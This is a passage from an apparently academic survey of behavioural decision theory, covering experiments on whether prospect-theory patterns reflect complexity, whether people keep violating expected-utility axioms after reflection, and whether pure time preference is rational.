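### Lotteries with the risk removed

*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea 2024) used this assumption to test whether prospect theory's patterns come from attitudes to risk. Oprea showed participants sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes each held $25 and 10 were empty. In the lottery version, a participant who took the set received the contents of one box, opened at random, so she had a 90% chance of $25. In the "mirror" version, she received the total from all the boxes divided by 100, which was $22.50 for certain.

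Oprea measured how much a participant valued a set by offering her a list of choices between the set and a sure sum, which rose by $1 with each row. The row where she switched to the sure sum showed her valuation. Someone who follows prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates values the lottery at about $17. If she also values the mirror at $17, she will take a sure $18 over the mirror's certain $22.50 and lose $4.50 for no reason.

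Many participants made such errors, undervaluing sets with many $25 boxes and overvaluing sets with few. They did the reverse when the boxes held losses. Prospect theory describes the same pattern for lotteries. Across eight sets, the pattern was on average 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries.

Oprea also tested people's reluctance to accept losses. Suppose a participant can accept or refuse an even chance of losing $10 or winning $16. The mirror version of this bet pays $3 for certain, so she cannot lose by accepting it. Participants still acted as if losses counted for more than gains in the mirrors, about 80% as strongly as in the risky bets.

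The people who made the largest errors in mirrors tended to depart furthest from average payoffs in lotteries. The correlation was 0.62 for departures in the direction that prospect theory predicts. By Oprea's classification, 82% of participants showed that pattern in mirrors, while only 14% showed it in lotteries but not in mirrors. Most participants said they used the same or mostly similar strategies for both.

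Oprea concludes that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a response to the difficulty of combining many possible payments into one value, which he calls complexity. For example, a woman might estimate a value by starting from $12.50, the middle of the range, and moving only 80% of the way to the right answer. She would then value the mirror that pays $22.50 at $20.50, and the one that pays $2.50 at $4.50. If she does the same with lotteries, she will seem to underweight large chances and overweight small ones, even though she cares only about the average payment.

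In another version of the experiment, participants stated a price instead of choosing from a list. This change affected their valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did. That is hard to explain if the valuations express a stable taste.

### Whether participants understood the mirrors

In 2025 Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu proposed instead that many participants had mistaken the mirrors for lotteries. The instructions included questions about how each version paid, and 75% of participants got at least one wrong. Among the remaining 25%, the median valuation of each mirror was at or near what it paid, but the median valuations of lotteries still followed prospect theory.

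In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) reproduces this result but argues that the median hides the errors. Suppose ten people value the mirror that pays $22.50. Six say $22.50, three say $16.50 and one says $24.50. The median is right, but the mean is $20.90, because most of the wrong answers are too low. Something similar happened in the experiment. Even among people who answered every question correctly, about three quarters of the errors in mirrors were in the direction prospect theory predicts. Their mean valuations clearly differed from what the mirrors paid, and their errors in mirrors still predicted how they valued lotteries.

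Oprea also says that the questions were there to teach the payment rule and did not measure how confused people were when the experiment began. Participants had to correct each wrong answer before moving on, and they made fewer mistakes as they went. He thinks those who made many mistakes were often just not trying hard, which would also explain why their later choices were less consistent.

The reply shows that some people who passed the test made systematic errors in mirrors. But the median shows that the typical person who passed valued mirrors correctly and still departed from average payoffs in lotteries, so a tendency to misvalue anything complicated does not explain that person's choices. The correlation is also ambiguous, because anyone who mistook mirrors for lotteries would treat the two alike.

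Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, a response to a blog post about the criticism, considers subtracting each person's errors in mirrors from their departures in lotteries. He reports that this leaves little of the pattern, even for the participants who seemed most sophisticated. The subtraction works only for people who understood the mirrors. A cautious man might value the lottery at $18 and also say $18 for the mirror because he thinks it is the same lottery. Subtracting his $4.50 error would wrongly suggest that he has no taste for safety.

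Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, makes a separate objection, which applies even if people treat mirrors and lotteries alike. Kahneman and Tversky never claimed that their patterns were rational or limited to risk. They based the patterns on general features of perception, such as people noticing changes in brightness or temperature more readily than absolute levels. Finding the same patterns without risk therefore supports prospect theory.

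Wakker traces the misunderstanding to the word "preference". Oprea uses it to mean the ranking that reflects what is good for a person by her own standards, while economists usually mean whatever ranking her choices reveal. Even if Oprea is right that people's choices do not show what they really want, those choices still reveal preferences in the usual sense, and prospect theory may describe them correctly. Oprea accepts that prospect theory describes real behaviour, and says he is asking whether that behaviour reflects tastes or shortcuts.

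Wakker points out that prospect theory is useful even if the patterns it describes are errors. In 2001, he and two co-authors used it to remove such errors from people's answers and estimate what they really wanted.

### Complexity and noisy choices

Complexity may also make choices less reliable without pushing them in any particular direction. To measure this, Enke and Shubatt (2023, *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*) paid people to say which of two lotteries had the higher average payoff. These questions have right answers, so Enke and Shubatt could see which features of 2,220 problems led to mistakes. They combined the features into an index that predicts how often people will get such a question wrong.

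The most important feature is how much two lotteries differ beyond the difference in their average payoffs. Suppose one option is a sure $20 and the other is an even chance of $0 or $44. The gamble's outcomes are $20 below and $24 above the sure amount, so the average gap is $22. The average payoffs differ by only $2, which leaves an excess of $20. If the gamble pays $21 or $23 instead, the gaps are $1 and $3, which average $2. There is then no excess, and it is easy to see that the gamble is better.

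Enke and Shubatt then applied the index to about one million ordinary choices in 11,000 problems, including the large collection that Peterson and colleagues used. People contradicted their earlier answers more often in the most complex problems than in the least complex, and they also chose the option with the lower average payoff more often. Both rates rose by 35 to 39 percentage points. The index explained at least 1.8 times as much of the variation in inconsistent choices and other signs of error as did the closeness of the options' values under prospect theory. Letting the error scale in the logit rule rise with complexity improved the model's fit by 14%. In Enke and Shubatt's own data, this improved the fit more than adding all the parts of prospect theory did.

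Noise of this kind can look like caution. Suppose a woman cares only about her average winnings and chooses between a sure $20 and a gamble that pays $22 on average. She takes the gamble 88% of the time if it is easy to assess and her error scale is 1, but only 60% of the time if its payoffs are more spread out and her error scale rises to 5. She takes the riskier gamble less often only because it is harder to assess, but she seems to dislike risk. If the sure sum is $24, the same change raises how often she gambles from 12% to 40%, and she seems to like risk. A researcher who mostly uses problems where the gamble pays more on average than the sure sum will therefore mistake noise for caution.

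The index depends on the assumption that whatever makes averages hard to compare also makes it hard for people to tell what they want. This is plausible, and Enke and Shubatt support it by showing that people feel less sure of their choices when the index is high. But they also assume from the start that distorted probabilities are errors. Buchak would reject that second assumption, and the million choices cannot show whether it is right.

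An experiment can sometimes separate noise from taste by letting people choose again. Expected utility theory implies that nobody should strictly prefer a random mixture of two lotteries to both of the lotteries. Yet many people mix lotteries when they can. Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, asked 900 people to choose how to mix two lotteries, and later to mix one of the original lotteries with the mixture they had made. Suppose a man gives 70% of the weight to lottery A and 30% to lottery B. If he likes that mixture best, he should later give it all the weight when mixing it with A, but if he likes A better and is unsure each time, he should lean towards A again. About 75% of the answers from people who had made a mixture fitted noisy choice, and less than 15% fitted a taste for mixing.

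### Three tests that disagree

Bernheim and colleagues compared three ways of identifying improvable choices, in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. In a typical problem, participants chose between a gamble with an 80% chance of $30, worth $24 on average, and a sure sum of either $23 or $25. In the riskless version, the first option paid 0.8 × $30 for certain. The sure sum was $1 above the average about as often as $1 below, so someone who always took the higher average would choose the sure sum about half the time. So would someone who made random errors unrelated to which option was safe. In the problems with risk, participants chose the sure sum about three quarters of the time, so such random errors alone cannot explain their caution.

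The first test checked whether people understood the options. Participants filled in a table showing the chance and payment attached to each colour of ticket in a bag. They made mistakes in 11% of the tables for risky problems. When their tables were correct, they took the sure sum 75% of the time, compared with 67% when their tables were wrong, so misunderstanding does not seem to cause the caution. But in riskless problems, where the right answer is known, the test missed about a quarter of the choices in which people took the smaller sum.

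The second test measured how confident people felt, on a scale from 0 to 100. They took the sure sum 43% of the time when their confidence was below 50, and 78% of the time otherwise. If low confidence is a sign of error, this test implies that people err by not being cautious enough.

The third test used Oprea's method of checking whether the same pattern appears without risk. Participants favoured the option that matched the sure sum in 64% of the riskless problems, which suggests that the cautious choice is the error. The tests also gave conflicting results on the common ratio effect, in which people take more risk when both options' chances of winning are cut by the same proportion.

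To find out what low confidence means, Bernheim and colleagues then asked 600 people to rate eight possible reasons for being less than fully confident. In risky problems, only 22% of choices had a top-rated reason that implied the person might have chosen badly, such as not having understood the options. For half of the choices, a top-rated reason was that the chosen option was risky. Someone may be sure that she wants to gamble and still say she is not confident, because she might lose. In riskless problems, 52% of choices had a top-rated reason that implied a possible mistake. A more precise question about confidence, from earlier work by Enke and others, raised the figure for risky problems to only 38%. These results also weaken the support that Enke and Shubatt draw from how unsure people feel.

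To examine the third test, Bernheim and colleagues tried to make clear that the riskless problems involved no risk. In some conditions, participants filled in the table just before each choice. In others, they saw an on-screen reminder that there was no risk. One experiment, with 1,200 people, used a display much closer to Oprea's. The table below gives the share of choices for the sure sum, or for its counterpart in the riskless problems. A person who always chose the option with the higher average would score about 50% in every row.

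| Participants or problems | With risk | Without risk |
|---|---|---|
| Table filled in after all the choices | 76% | 64% |
| Table filled in before each choice | 74% | 55% |
| As above, with the riskless problem mistaken for a risky one | – | 71% |
| As above, with the riskless problem recognised as riskless | – | 53% |
| Display like Oprea's, with a reminder | 76% | 53% |
| Display like Oprea's, no errors on the quiz | 81% | 49% |

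Caution stayed about as strong in the risky problems but almost disappeared from the riskless ones once people understood them. The common ratio effect also shrank sharply in most of these comparisons. Most of the similarity between the two kinds of problem therefore seems to come from people who thought both were risky.

These results also count against Oprea's explanation of the quiz errors. If careless people use the same shortcuts everywhere, careful people should be less cautious in lotteries as well as in mirrors. Instead, people with no quiz errors were slightly more cautious in lotteries. In the main experiment, people who made mistakes in the practice questions were more likely to misread riskless problems later, even after being corrected.

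A small bias remained in some riskless problems even when people knew there was no risk. Arithmetic mistakes do not explain it, because they did not favour either option. Some people seem to distrust their own calculations. In a further experiment with 375 people, when the better option was on the right, participants chose it 93% of the time if only the other option needed calculation, but 84% if only the better one did. For someone who doubts her arithmetic, a sum she has to calculate is uncertain, so she may avoid it for the same reason she avoids a lottery. She could still choose better in the riskless problem, but her choice there gives no reason to think that her caution about real lotteries is an error.

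### What is left of the complexity account

The evidence that complexity makes choices noisier is strong, and the dispute over mirrors hardly affects it. Economists who ignore this noise can misjudge how cautious people are. The bolder claim, that people's caution about small gambles is mostly a mistake in valuing complicated options, has lost much of its support. People are cautious about lotteries they understand, and most do not make similar errors when they understand that there is no risk.

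But this does not show that their caution is a taste. In one of Bernheim and colleagues' experiments, 82% of participants said they used arithmetic in the riskless problems, compared with 48% in the risky ones. Someone may calculate that 0.8 × $30 is $24 in the riskless problem and still judge an 80% chance of $30 by feel. If her impressions of money are imprecise, as Khaw, Li and Woodford propose, she could be too cautious about the lottery without making any error in the riskless problem. Comparing risky choices with their riskless mirrors would miss an error that appears only when people do not calculate. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that neither low confidence nor matching patterns is a reliable sign that a choice is improvable, so it remains unclear how many risky choices are.

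The complexity account may also explain how people price lotteries better than how they choose between them. Oprea's main evidence concerns valuations, whereas Bernheim and colleagues asked people to choose between two options and did not test reluctance to accept losses. People who price a long shot often set the price higher than their own choices imply, and the valuations Oprea collected changed greatly with the way he asked for them. Wakker expects prospect theory's patterns to appear in mirrors in better experiments, provided the instructions are clear and the problems complex enough. If they do appear, the typical participant who understands the mirrors should make the errors too, not just a minority large enough to move the mean.

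## Whether people keep their departures after reflection

A defender of expected utility theory can accept that people often break its axioms and still claim that people would follow them if they thought longer. On this view, most departures are like arithmetic mistakes, which people correct once they notice them.

Experimenters can test the claim by showing someone that her choices conflict with an axiom and seeing whether she changes the choices, rejects the axiom or does neither. In 2010 the economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed that a choice is rational for a person if she stands by it once she understands the axiom it violates, and irrational for her if she wants to change it. By this standard, the same choice could be rational for one person and irrational for another.

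### Savage's correction

Savage carried out this test on himself. When he first saw Allais's problem he preferred A to B and D to C, as many people do. He then set out the options as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. He saw that, on the only tickets where the options differ, both pairs offer the same choice between a certain fortune and a 10/11 chance of one five times as large. He preferred the certain fortune, so he stayed with A and switched from D to C. He wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error" by switching. He granted that preferences are subjective and in one sense cannot be wrong, but thought that in a subtler sense they can be.

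Savage had built his theory on a version of independence, so his correction is weak evidence about anyone else. In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon tried something similar with business executives. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) recounts that they made choices, read arguments for and against several axioms, and then discussed their answers for about half an hour. Most of their choices agreed with the axioms either at the start or after the discussion. But later researchers pointed out that MacCrimmon may have steered them without meaning to.

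In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people hypothetical choices like Allais's, then showed them a written argument against what they had chosen. Few changed their answers. In a second experiment, people read arguments for both sides before choosing. They rated the argument against independence as more convincing, yet most of them chose consistently with independence in the Allais problem. People's opinions of a principle may therefore be a poor guide to how they choose.

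In *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, Humphrey and Kruse (2024) repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2024), these people did not systematically break Savage's version of independence before they read the arguments for and against it, but they did afterwards. Reading the arguments may therefore have led them to break the axiom. Results like this depend on how well the experimenter writes each argument, though. A vivid warning about going home with nothing may move more readers than a remark about ticket numbers, even if few of them would adopt the warning as a general rule.

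### Asking people which rules they want

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) avoided persuasion by asking people beforehand which rules they wanted to follow. Their main experiment had three stages and 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

In the first stage, participants saw rules as pictures in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries. For transitivity, the picture showed that if a participant chose blue over green and green over red, the experimenters would give her blue over red. She decided whether to let them apply the rule or make that last choice herself. Her decision could determine what she earned, so she had a reason to turn down rules she disliked.

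The six axioms were dominance, transitivity, independence, branch independence, irrelevant alternatives and consistency. Branch independence is narrower than independence, and the Allais choices violate it. It requires that if two lotteries share a payoff with the same probability, changing that payoff in both does not change which one a person prefers. Irrelevant alternatives requires her to keep her choice when an option she turned down is no longer available. Consistency requires her to choose the same way when offered the same pair again. Participants also saw the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that would give them red over blue, to catch people who would agree to anything. About 85% wanted each axiom, and about 10% wanted its opposite.

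In the second stage, participants faced 33 lottery problems, which Nielsen and Rehbeck chose because people had broken the axioms in similar ones. People who had asked for an axiom broke it 30% of the time, and those who had not asked for it broke it 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This result gives no sign that people who accept the axioms are more likely to follow them, a link Friedman and Savage had hoped for.

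In the third stage, participants saw each conflict between their choices and the rules they had asked for. For example, a participant might pick a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7, but pick the 40% chance of $6 once the $7 option is gone. She could change either choice, withdraw her request for the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases, renounced the axiom in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. In the remaining 3%, they did both or changed their choices in a way that still broke the axiom. The averages conceal large differences between the axioms:

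| Axiom | Changed choices to fit | Renounced the axiom | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 29% | 21% | 49% |

The unresolved cases are hard to interpret. Someone may leave a conflict unresolved because she values the rule but still wants to make an exception, or because she is tired. In a version of the experiment where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved and 65% of their last.

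People who leave a violation uncorrected may not be endorsing it. Dominance was the most popular rule, with 90% of participants asking for it, but people corrected their violations of it least often. Hardly anyone would knowingly defend taking the worse of two lotteries, so many of those who did not correct their choice probably did not see that they had done this, even with an explanation on the screen.

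Nielsen and Rehbeck then tested independence on 500 people online. People who had picked independence as a rule changed their choices to fit it in 31% of violations, the same rate as for people who had picked the opposite rule and then violated that. Some people seem to go along with whichever rule they picked, so we cannot take every correction as a sign that independence appeals to them.

The online participants also answered puzzles like the one about the bat and the ball, where a quick answer is usually wrong. Below-average scorers changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of violations and renounced it in 17%, compared with 27% and 30% for above-average scorers. People who sided with independence responded after 28 seconds, compared with 41 for those who renounced it. These are only correlations, but if careful thought led people to accept independence, one would expect higher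 scorers and slower responders to side with it more often.

### Which axioms people return to

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the Ohio data one axiom at a time. They asked whether people changed their choices to fit an axiom more often than to fit its opposite, and corrected for some people contributing many more violations than others. They found a clear difference only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives.

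For some axioms, this comparison provides little evidence. So few people asked for the opposite of consistency that there were only seven violations of it to compare. People who violated consistency itself usually corrected their choices, so it is still reasonable to think they regarded the violations as slips. The evidence on independence is much better, because the online experiment recorded 471 violations of the axiom and 216 of its opposite, and people treated the two kinds of violation almost identically.

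Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. Participants who had asked to follow the axiom but broke it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% among those who had asked to follow the opposite rule and broke that. This supports the original result, but most violations remained even for an axiom that people seem to accept. Inattention may be one reason, since 51% of participants asked to follow the opposite rule, which almost nobody should want.

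People may leave their violations of independence uncorrected because they reject the axiom or because they cannot see how it applies. Bayle and colleagues discuss both explanations and note that independence, branch independence and dominance all involve mixtures of lotteries, which are harder to think about than a simple ranking. The results for dominance support the second explanation. But in experiments by Slovic and Tversky and by Humphrey and Kruse, people read an argument that spelled out how independence applied to their choices, and many still violated it. Probably some people reject independence and others do not see how it applies, but we cannot tell from the Ohio experiment how many there are of each.

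### Why a similar experiment gave the opposite result

The later version of *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, by Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), reports an experiment with the same three stages and nearly the reverse result. The participants were 237 people at the University of Bonn. In one problem, they chose between two options whose payoffs depended on a random number from 1 to 100:

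| Option | 1–18 | 19–38 | 39–80 | 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| M | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both options give a 20% chance of €30, but L gives a 42% chance of €9 and M only 38%, so L dominates M. Yet if the number is above 80, someone who took L gets nothing and knows she could have had €30 from M. Under a simple version of regret theory that squares each difference, M scores about 195 and L about 122, so a person who wants to avoid regret has a reason to take M.

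Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and changing her choices to fit it, and intentional if she still broke the axiom at the end and did not endorse it. They examined four axioms, which gave 948 cases, one for each person and axiom. The person never broke the axiom in 59% of cases, and another 16% were unclear. About 70% of the remaining 240 cases were intentional.

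Part of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at people who had asked for an axiom and then broken it, which leaves out anyone who rejected it from the start. Herweg and colleagues included these people. Excluding them lowered the intentional share by about 30 percentage points for each axiom, and the paper's figures imply an overall share of about 41%. But including them can count mistakes as intentional, because someone may decline an axiom that she expects to follow anyway, or because she likes choosing for herself, and then break it without noticing and leave her choices unchanged.

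Differences remain even among people who had asked for the axiom. The table below gives the share of their clearly resolved violations in which they changed their choices instead of renouncing the axiom.

| Axiom | Ohio experiment | Bonn experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 58% | 87% |
| Transitivity | 93% | 57% |
| Consistency | 100% | 55% |
| Branch independence | 100% | 38% |

Some of these shares rest on few cases: branch independence in Ohio had only about a dozen. Still, people in Bonn were more willing to give up every axiom except dominance.

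The two experiments tested different things under the name "consistency". In Ohio, it meant making the same choice when the same pair came up twice. In Bonn, it meant treating two lotteries alike if they give the same chances of the same payoffs, even if those payoffs coincide with different payoffs from the alternative. Someone who wants to avoid regret has a reason to violate the Bonn requirement but not the Ohio one.

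To see whether regret mattered, Herweg and colleagues showed another 112 people the same problems without any information about how the payoffs line up. The intentional share was 83% for transitivity, 71% for consistency and 86% for branch independence, close to the shares in the main experiment. This counts against regret as the main explanation. The consistency result also casts doubt on the label "intentional", because those problems now showed people exactly the same pair twice. Few people can have a principled reason to choose differently the second time, so many who did were probably indifferent or did not bother to change their answers.

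The results for dominance were quite different. In the main experiment, 52% of people violated it at least once, but nobody did with the simpler display. People seem to accept dominance whenever they can see that it applies and have no competing reason, such as regret, to ignore it.

Other changes may have mattered too. Participants in Ohio saw sensible rules mixed with absurd ones, which may have made the sensible ones look better. In Bonn, where no rules were absurd, only 61% of people on average asked for an axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck also told people that their choices were inconsistent with a "decision rule" and had them deal with one conflict at a time. Herweg and colleagues only told people what a "choice assistant" would have picked, and let them revisit all their choices about an axiom together, including those that did not conflict with it. Because these changes were made together,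 we cannot tell how much each contributed.

### Breaking independence into small steps

Dividing independence into simpler requirements might help people who have trouble seeing how it applies. Benjamin and colleagues did this with 596 Cornell University students, who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement.

In one version, a participant chooses at age 35 between a safe portfolio that pays $100,000 a year in retirement and a portfolio of shares. The shares have an even chance of doing well. If they do, at 50 she can lock in $150,000 a year or take an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000. If they do badly, she can lock in $72,000 or take an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000.

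The same plan can appear in several forms. Someone who picks the shares and always takes the later gamble has a 25% chance of $225,000, a 50% chance of $108,000 and a 25% chance of $52,000. A participant might see this plan as a tree of decisions or as a simple list of chances. Benjamin and colleagues identified six small changes of form that should not affect a maximiser's choices. If someone's choices stay the same across all six changes and also satisfy transitivity, completeness and continuity, they follow expected utility theory for choices over time. Benjamin and colleagues assumed completeness and continuity without testing them.

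When a participant chose differently in two forms, she saw both choices side by side and decided whether it made sense for them to differ. If she thought they should match, she could say which better represented her preference. The experimenters also asked about pairs of choices that already matched, so being asked did not in itself signal an error.

Among the 237 students who returned for a second session a few weeks later, conflicts between forms fell from 22.4% of the possible cases at the start to 8.4% at the end. Circular choices fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. Students changed their answers in 46% of the conflicting cases but in only 1.9% of the matching ones, so they were not simply changing answers because someone asked. They may still have felt that the experimenters wanted consistent answers. The investments were imaginary, so students lost no money by giving such answers.

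One kind of conflict did not decline, in which students made different choices at 50 depending on whether they had turned down the safe portfolio at 35. Its rate was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. These students may have decided on reflection that a lost guarantee matters, but no single account of its effect would fit them all, because about as many became more cautious after turning down the safe portfolio as became bolder.

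These results favour expected utility more than the results on independence as a whole do. Someone who accepts each small step, along with completeness and continuity, is committed to independence even if she doesn't realise it. Savage trusted the steps, but she could instead reply that one of them must be wrong because they lead to a conclusion she rejects.

Reflection can also bring choices closer to expected utility when no one mentions axioms. Benjamin and colleagues describe an experiment by Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman, who let people revise some of their earlier choices between risky options without pointing out any conflict. A version of Afriat's index that measures consistency with expected utility rose from 0.676 to 0.761, which closed only about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. People could revise just some of their choices, so this rise may understate how much reflection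 would help.

### Whether reflection uncovers preferences or creates them

In 2016 the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised the idea that someone who changes her choice after reflection has found out what she really wanted. They argued that many economists treat a person as an inner rational agent inside a psychological shell. On this view, the inner agent has consistent preferences, but the shell distorts them before she chooses. Economists who want to know what is good for her then try to remove the distortion.

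They object that nobody has explained how the inner agent would come to have consistent preferences. Reasoning well doesn't guarantee them. Suppose a man takes cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is there. He may have no false beliefs and make no error in logic, but feel more like eating whatever is in front of him. If so, correcting for errors would not change his choices.

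Savage's case raises the same difficulty. To conclude that he should choose the same way in both pairs, he had to assume that the 89 tickets on which the options agree do not matter, and Buchak denies this. Independence also did not determine which choice he should change. He would have been just as consistent if he had kept D and switched from A to B.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can attribute underlying preferences to a person without supposing that there is a second agent inside her. As Benjamin and colleagues report his view, such preferences are an account of her deepest priorities, and she can accept or reject that account. It could be useful even if nothing in her mind matches it exactly, much as a biographer might describe someone's priorities better than that person could.

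This is a good answer to the charge that economists must believe in an inner agent. But it uses the person's own judgment as the test, so that judgment needs to be reasonably steady. If she affirms one account on Monday and a different one on Thursday, we learn little from either about what matters most to her. If reflection uncovers something already there, people who reflect twice should arrive at similar answers.

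Benjamin and colleagues checked this with the students who came back for a second session. The choices a student made at the start of each session, before reconsidering, matched 68.1% of the time. The choices made at the end of each session matched 72.2% of the time, so students were not just picking any consistent set of answers to please the experimenters. But the increase was only four percentage points, and more than a quarter of the choices still differed after two rounds of reflection. Some of these students faced different sums in the second session, but the increase was similar among those who faced the same sums, from 72.5% to 77.7%.

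When students changed a choice, they said 46% of the time that they had made a mistake at first, and 38% of the time that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take both answers as support for the axioms, because in both cases the student came to accept that her choices should match. But only the students who reported a mistake were saying that their first choice didn't reflect what they wanted at the time.

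*Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986) offers a way to understand reflection without assuming hidden preferences. It argues that people construct their preferences, and that an expected utility analysis is one argument they can use to construct them. The analysis compares a person's decision with that of a gambler in a game of pure chance. This comparison is not always convincing, and other arguments are sometimes better. On this account, Savage made up his mind after finding a good argument.

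A preference that someone forms in this way can still be her own and deserve respect. A woman with no settled preference between two careers may think for months and then firmly want to be a doctor, but that would not mean she had wanted to be one all along. Similarly, people might come to satisfy the axioms after enough reflection, even if they had no preferences that satisfied them when they made their original choices.

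## Whether it is rational to weight parts of one's life unequally

A person can satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory whether she cares equally about every year of her life or twice as much about her thirties as about her sixties. The axioms restrict how her preferences between lotteries relate to one another, but not what she may want from her life, so we need other arguments to decide whether unequal weights are rational.

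### Whole lives as outcomes

The outcomes of a lottery can be whole lives. Suppose a woman's life has two periods of equal length, and we can measure her well-being in each on a single scale. In one possible life, (10, 0), her well-being is 10 in the earlier period and 0 in the later one. Another possible life is (4, 5). The first contains more total well-being, 10 against 9.

She might prefer the second life because she cares more about the later period. If each unit of later well-being counts w times as much to her as a unit of earlier well-being, the first life is worth 10 to her and the second is worth 4 + 5w. She prefers the second if w is more than 1.2.

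Or she might prefer it because it is more even. Suppose she takes the square root of her well-being in each period and adds the results:

√10 + √0 ≈ 3.16

√4 + √5 ≈ 4.24

She then prefers the second life, although she doesn't favour either period.

Both preferences can satisfy the four axioms. She can use either formula to give every possible life a utility, and then rank lotteries over lives by expected utility. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, preferences formed this way satisfy the axioms whatever formula she uses.

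We can tell the two preferences apart by reversing the order of the periods in a life. Someone who only values evenness is indifferent between (10, 0) and (0, 10). Someone who counts later well-being 1.5 times as much values the first at 10 and the second at 15. She has a pure time preference, which means she gives well-being more or less weight only because of when it occurs. Temporal neutrality is the view that equal amounts of one's own well-being deserve equal weight whenever they occur. Someone who values evenness can accept this view, because a period with a well-being of 4 counts the same to her whether it comes first or last. So temporal neutrality doesn't require her to choose the life with the largest total.

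Valuing evenness over time is also different from being cautious about risk. If the woman squares the sum of her square roots, she still ranks lives in the same order. But she now prefers an even chance of (9, 9) or (1, 1), which has an expected utility of 20, to (4, 4) for certain, which has a utility of 16. Without the squaring, both options would have an expected utility of 4 and she would be indifferent.

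### Good reasons to spend unevenly

People often have reasons to spend more at one time than another even if they weight their well-being equally at all times. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, lists three reasons to prefer $100 now to $100 in a year: you could invest the money, you may be richer next year and need it less, or you may die before you can spend it. None of these is a reason to prefer well-being itself sooner if you are certain to have it either way. You can't invest well-being, and a unit of it is by definition worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one.

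Money can also do more good at some ages than at others because of people's health. Suppose $1,000 spent on walking holidays would bring a couple three units of well-being at 65 but only one at 85. If they weighted both ages equally, they would spend the money at 65, because that would bring them the most well-being in total.

The economist William Stanley Jevons separated these considerations in 1871. Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, describes his rule for getting the most out of a stock of goods, which is to spread it over time so that

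v₁p₁q₁ = v₂p₂q₂ = … = vₙpₙqₙ

Here v is the utility of a little more spending in a period, p is the probability of being able to enjoy it, and q is the weight a person gives that period's utility because of how far away it is. Jevons thought that a sensible person would allow for p but set every q to 1.

Suppose a woman divides $100 between now and later, and the utility of spending in each period is its square root. If she has a 50% chance of living to the later period and weights both periods equally, she maximises expected utility by spending $80 now and $20 later. If she also gives later utility half the weight, she should spend about $94 now and $6 later. But someone with a 25% chance of surviving who weights both periods equally would choose the same split. We can't tell from people's spending whether they have a pure time preference unless we know what they expect and how useful money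 will be to them.

A preference for a particular date may not be a pure time preference. *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?* (Callender, 2022) gives the example of wanting flowers on your tenth wedding anniversary. You would care much less about getting them a week later, but only because of what the date commemorates.

Some economists thought people neglect the future because they can't imagine it clearly. Arthur Pigou blamed a defective "telescopic faculty". If a man saves too little because he underestimates how much he will enjoy being seventy, he has made a factual mistake, and correcting it would change his choice. In *Rationality and Time*, the philosopher Derek Parfit sets such mistakes aside by imagining Proximus, a man who cares more about his near future just because it is near. Proximus often postpones a pain even though he knows this will make it much worse. He knows all the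 facts, thinks clearly and doesn't regret his attitude.

### Whether timing is an arbitrary reason

Philosophers call Proximus's attitude near bias. The usual objection to it is that it is arbitrary. Henry Sidgwick argued in the nineteenth century, and John Rawls in 1971, that the mere fact that something happens earlier or later is not a reason to care about it more. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, a survey of the debate, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

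1. A rational person's preferences don't depend on arbitrary differences.
2. Whether an experience comes soon or much later is an arbitrary difference.
3. So a rational person doesn't prefer one experience to another because it comes sooner.

A difference is arbitrary in this sense if it gives the person no reason to prefer one thing to the other. Taste can still give someone a reason. The difference between chocolate and vanilla ice cream may not by itself give anyone a reason to choose chocolate, but you have a good reason to choose it if you enjoy chocolate and don't enjoy vanilla.

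Podgorski uses a stranger case to show why the argument is appealing. Garfield hates being in pain on Mondays. Pain feels the same to him on any day, yet he would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday. He is also relieved to learn that a childhood accident he had forgotten happened on a Tuesday. Most people would think something is wrong with Garfield's preferences, and the obvious explanation is that the day of the week gives him no reason to care more or less about pain. If so, one may ask why distance from today should give Proximus a reason.

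One could answer that a later pain hurts just as much when it comes. Parfit calls this an excellent argument, but points out that an egoist can't use it. An egoist cares less about a pain if it is somebody else's, although other people's pains hurt just as much as his own. Proximus can ask him why people may take into account who feels a pain but not when they feel it. The argument is therefore more useful to people who think we should care equally about everyone than to egoists.

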